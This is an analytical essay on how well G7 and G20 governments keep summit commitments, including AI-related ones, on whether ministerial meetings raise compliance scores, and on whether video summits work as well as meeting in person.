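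Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* covers a much wider field, which includes quantum computing and goes back to the "digital divide" in 2000. It reports average compliance of 74% across 22 assessed commitments. In June 2026 Kirton gave 74% as the figure for AI and quantum commitments alone, with the United States at 76%. Scott also gives 76% for the United States, so Kirton's 74% is almost certainly the average for the wider field.

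The 74% figure is a bit doubtful. Scott gives 72% as the lowest score for any year and puts 2000, 2023 and 2024 above 90%. If each of those three years contributed even one commitment, the other nineteen would have to average about 70%, which is below that minimum. Scott's separate scores for the eight members average about 77%. The safest reading is that compliance on digital subjects is close to the G7's normal level.

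The newest scores are for the 2025 summit in Kananaskis. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and found average compliance of 80%, down from 90–96% for the previous four summits. Two of the 20 were about AI, and both scored 88%. In one, the leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and in the other to use AI in energy systems and supply chains.

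Neither has much to do with safety, and few of the other AI promises from that summit did either. By Kirton's count, 8 of the 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement recognised any risk, compared with 21 of 24 in 2018. Even that count is generous, because one of the eight was to help small firms adopt AI "that respects personal data and intellectual property rights". None of the eight mentions dangerous capabilities, and the analysts scored none of them. The leaders' promise at Apulia in 2024 to deepen coordination between their AI institutes would have been a more useful test, but Kirton's table has no score for any AI commitment from that year.

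A high score could also hide the most important failure, because the average gives Italy the same weight as the United States, where most of the leading developers are. If seven members kept a promise to test frontier models before release and the United States refused, the score would be (7 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75, or 88%, the same as the two AI promises of 2025 received.

The ratings are better for comparing members on the same promise, because every member is then judged against the same wording. They can also expose a clear failure, such as the promise at Kananaskis to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including a set of minimum criteria. It got the summit's lowest score, 31%, and no member got +1. A promise to "continue to work with" poorer countries on infrastructure scored 100%. The roadmap was a specific piece of work that somebody had to finish, so the scores don't mean that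 governments cared three times as much about infrastructure.

### Do ministers' meetings raise compliance?

The Toronto researchers often recommend that leaders have ministers meet on the same subject. This is plausible because ministers control staff and budgets, and a meeting gives them a deadline for having something to report. The best-known evidence comes from comparisons within single subjects.

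One of these is by Julia Kulik in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, the collection that also contains Scott's essay. On gender equality, the summits with the highest compliance averaged 90% and coincided with two ministerial meetings on the subject, while those with the lowest averaged 61% and coincided with one. The meeting counts are probably totals for all the best years and all the worst, because the G7's ministers for gender equality first met in 2017, and several of the best years, including 1996, 2002 and 2013, were before that. If so, there were too few meetings to support any conclusion. The best summits also created new bodies on gender equality and gave the subject slightly more space in their texts.

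For energy, Kokotsis reports compliance of 100% in years when energy ministers met or leaders created a new energy body, compared with an average of 85%. Because this figure groups the two kinds of years together, it is impossible to tell which of the two actions mattered. The 100% figure also depends on whether joint meetings count, since energy ministers met jointly with climate and environment ministers in Berlin in 2022, and compliance that year was 94%.

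Yudina finds that compliance with promises on Ukraine coincides with the activity of the foreign ministers. Compliance rose from 63% for the 2021 summit to 100% for 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 is an obvious explanation for both the ministers' activity and the governments' action. Ministers' meetings may have helped to coordinate sanctions, but they are very unlikely to account for the whole increase.

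Rapson and Kirton's statistical model is a better attempt because it includes many influences at once. They used 5,994 ratings for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20, each covering one member's record on one commitment. A ministerial meeting before the summit was associated with 30% higher compliance in the G7 and 55% higher in the G20.

These percentages are presumably changes in the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the same G7 model, a mention of democracy or human rights raises compliance by 105%, and a promise with a 62% chance of success can't become 105% more likely. For an average G7 promise, the odds are 62 ÷ 38, or about 1.63. Raising them by 30% gives 2.12, or a 68% chance. For an average G20 promise, the chance would rise from 54% to about 65%. A ministers' meeting is therefore associated with an improvement of roughly six to eleven percentage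 points.

Even that is an association, and all the factors in the model together account for only 7.3% of the variation in compliance in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20. Rapson and Kirton used McFadden's pseudo R², which usually gives low numbers, so the model fits better than these percentages suggest. But they accept that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or chance.

The researchers also trained a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. It correctly predicted 88% of G7 results and 86% of G20 results in data kept out of training, compared with 67% for their simpler regression. Guessing "fully met" every time would be right about 62% of the time for the G7. However, accurate predictions don't show how to improve compliance. Knowing that Italy usually scores lower than Britain helps predict Italy's results, but doesn't show how to change its behaviour. And if the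 researchers split the ratings at random, the training data may have included seven members' results on the same promise the model was tested on for the eighth, which would make prediction easier.

### Other explanations for the link

G7 hosts schedule ministerial meetings on subjects they care about, often ones where ministries already have money and programmes. Governments would probably keep their promises on these subjects more often than on others even if the ministers never met. To isolate the effect of the meetings, researchers would need to compare subjects of similar importance, some with meetings and some without.

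Part of the link may also come from the scoring itself. Under the manual, attending a follow-up meeting counts as compliance. If leaders promise to continue discussions on AI and their digital ministers then meet, the meeting is the evidence that they kept the promise. This is a particular problem for another of Rapson and Kirton's findings, that a ministerial meeting after a G20 summit was associated with 49% higher odds of compliance.

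Compliance scores can also reward easy promises. In the G20 model, mentioning a date lowers the odds of compliance by 40%, and mentioning a sum of money lowers them by 55%. For an average promise, the chance of full compliance would fall from 54% to about 41% with a date and 35% with a sum. A government that wanted a high score would therefore avoid both. That would be a mistake, because a deadline makes failure visible and may still make governments do more. In contrast to the G20 model, Kokotsis found that energy promises with deadlines scored 88%, slightly above average. Ministers may also prepare promises that they already know they can keep, in which case a meeting would raise the score by making the promise less ambitious.

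Finally, governments might have acted without any promise. G7 members were already paying for AI programmes for small firms before Kananaskis, and they had commercial reasons to continue. A fairer test would compare them with similar countries outside the G7, such as Australia and South Korea, but none of these studies does so. The comparison between participants and outsiders for the nuclear security convention, though imperfect, did include countries that had made no pledge at a summit.

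Ministers' meetings probably help, if only because someone has to turn a leader's promise into a budget and a work plan. In the Hiroshima AI Process, for example, ministers wrote the code of conduct and organised the monitoring. But the scores show a modest effect at best, and some of it may disappear with better measurement.

### What leaders can learn from a face

No compliance data settles whether leaders do better in person, so the debate over video starts with whether leaders can learn each other's intentions by talking. Many international relations theorists regard conversation between leaders as "cheap talk", because each has reasons to mislead the other. Holmes (2013) disagrees, arguing in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that meeting in person helps leaders read each other's intentions. Holmes's explanation involves mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we do something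 and when we watch someone else do it. In William & Mary's *FaceTime vs. face time*, Holmes adds that in-person meetings build empathy and trust that are very hard to create by other means.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people. Meeting in person may make a leader more confident about someone's intentions without making the leader's judgment more accurate. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

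*Does UNGA Matter?*, published by the American think tank fp21, lists four conditions for a social bond: physical presence, a barrier to outsiders, a shared focus of attention and a shared mood. Reagan and Gorbachev had all four. The leaders' session at Seoul lacked the first two, because the leaders were in different countries and eleven representatives of companies and other private bodies were on the call. However, fp21 cautions that researchers would have to do more work before claiming that face-to-face meetings lead to particular foreign policy outcomes.

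Experiments on ordinary video calls suggest a smaller loss than Holmes's argument might imply. According to Stanford Medicine's *For better video meetings, try taking turns talking* (2023), people generally worked as effectively by video as in person, but they switched speakers less often, and those who took fewer turns felt less positive about the conversation. This is only indirect evidence about summits, because the participants were not rival governments with secrets to protect. The Seoul session was so crowded that it left little room for turn-taking anyway.

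### Corridors, ceremony and prepared speeches

*All that's lost* (Naylor, 2020) makes the most direct case against virtual summits, arguing that they preserve the formal procedure but remove two things that make a summit useful. One is "inter-moments", the private chats and chance encounters between sessions. The other is "sublime governance", the flags, motorcades and ceremonies that set a summit apart from normal politics. In LSE's *Diplomacy at a distance* (2021), Naylor explains that the ceremony matters because a large and expensive spectacle makes failure more embarrassing, so leaders try harder to produce something that justifies it. Video has much less of this effect. Justin Trudeau, for example, joined the G20's emergency call in March 2020 from home, in front of his bookshelves.

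Video also makes it harder for leaders to speak in secret. A president can hint at a concession in a corridor and deny it later, but on a call has to assume that someone is recording, as Naylor (2021) points out in *The Threat of Virtual Summitry to the G7's Success*. Naylor accepts that video has practical benefits, such as lower costs, easier scheduling and no jet lag, but thinks they don't make up for the loss of private conversation.

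Naylor's main example is the G20's regular summit of November 2020, which Saudi Arabia moved online from Riyadh. Leaders mostly read prepared statements. The G20 Research Group found that several leaders used the video format to skip parts of the meeting and have a minister or sherpa sit in for them. The communiqué was 5,697 words long, the second shortest from the G20's fifteen regular summits.

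This is good evidence that leaders paid less attention, which is easy when nobody can see that they have left. It is weaker evidence that video reduced what they achieved, because the summit took place during a pandemic and less than three weeks after President Trump had lost an election. Leaders also read prepared statements at in-person summits, and sherpas have usually finished the text beforehand. A private conversation in person might still lead to an agreement on something else or make the next negotiation easier.

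*Virtual diplomatic summitry* (Hedling, 2024) describes how governments used virtual summits to keep up routine meetings through disruptions, while critics feared a loss of nuance and personal relationships. Both views can be correct, because leaders who already know one another may manage well by video for a year, but newly elected ones have fewer chances to get to know their counterparts.

### When negotiators had to settle something

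The European Union's recovery fund is a better test of bargaining because the leaders themselves had to resolve the dispute. In May 2020 the European Commission proposed a fund of €750 billion, with €500 billion in grants and the rest in loans. The Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden objected to the size of the grants. The leaders discussed the proposal by video on 19 June without agreeing. They met in Brussels on 17 July and, after four days and nights, reduced the grants to €390 billion and increased the loans by the same amount.

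The same leaders failed to agree on the proposal by video and then agreed on it in person. This fits Naylor's argument, since much of the Brussels bargaining took place in small groups between the formal sessions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video. The leaders treated the June call as a first discussion and already expected to meet in July, so nobody had a reason to give up a position early. EU leaders' video conferences also had only informal status, so they could not adopt the European Council's official conclusions.

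Governments also postponed the 2020 United Nations climate conference in Glasgow for a year rather than hold it online. Officials met by video for three weeks in June 2021 to prepare for it, but they had agreed beforehand to take no formal decisions. Video saved everyone the cost of travel, but some delegates from poorer countries struggled with bad connections and sessions in the middle of the night, so rich countries still had advantages.

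These talks show that governments thought video was suitable for explaining positions and narrowing options. Officials might have been able to decide more, but nobody let them try. G20 finance ministers agreed a debt suspension by video in April 2020, which shows that ministers can complete a deal that way if officials have settled most of it in advance.

Naylor expects governments to do more of the preparation online and have leaders meet in person to remove the last and hardest obstacles. That seems sensible when a text has such obstacles. If officials have already finished the text, flying twenty leaders to the same city has to be justified by what else they might do there.

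### Scores after the video summits

The G20 Research Group gave members an average of 72% for compliance with 11 commitments from the emergency video summit of March 2020, the same as the G20's average for all earlier summits. Germany scored 95% and Mexico 50%. This may indicate that promises made by video are not much weaker than those made in person.

That equality is hard to interpret because the analysts covered only two months, compared with about a year for most summits, and scores tend to rise as governments get more time. After Kananaskis, for example, the average rose from 75% at the halfway point to 80%. The video summit may therefore have done better than usual, but governments also had other reasons to act quickly in the first months of the pandemic.

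The other summits of the period add little evidence. The G7 Research Group assessed 20 of the 26 commitments from the G7's video summit of 16 March 2020 over nearly fourteen months, but only 20 of the 148 from Kananaskis, so the two samples are hard to compare. The G7's 2021 summit, which scored 90%, doesn't count as a video summit because the leaders met in person in Cornwall. Every summit of 2020 dealt mainly with Covid-19, so the effects of video are hard to separate from those of the emergency. The scores give no sign that governments broke more of the promises they made by video, but one two-month result from a crisis is too little to show that they keep such promises equally well.
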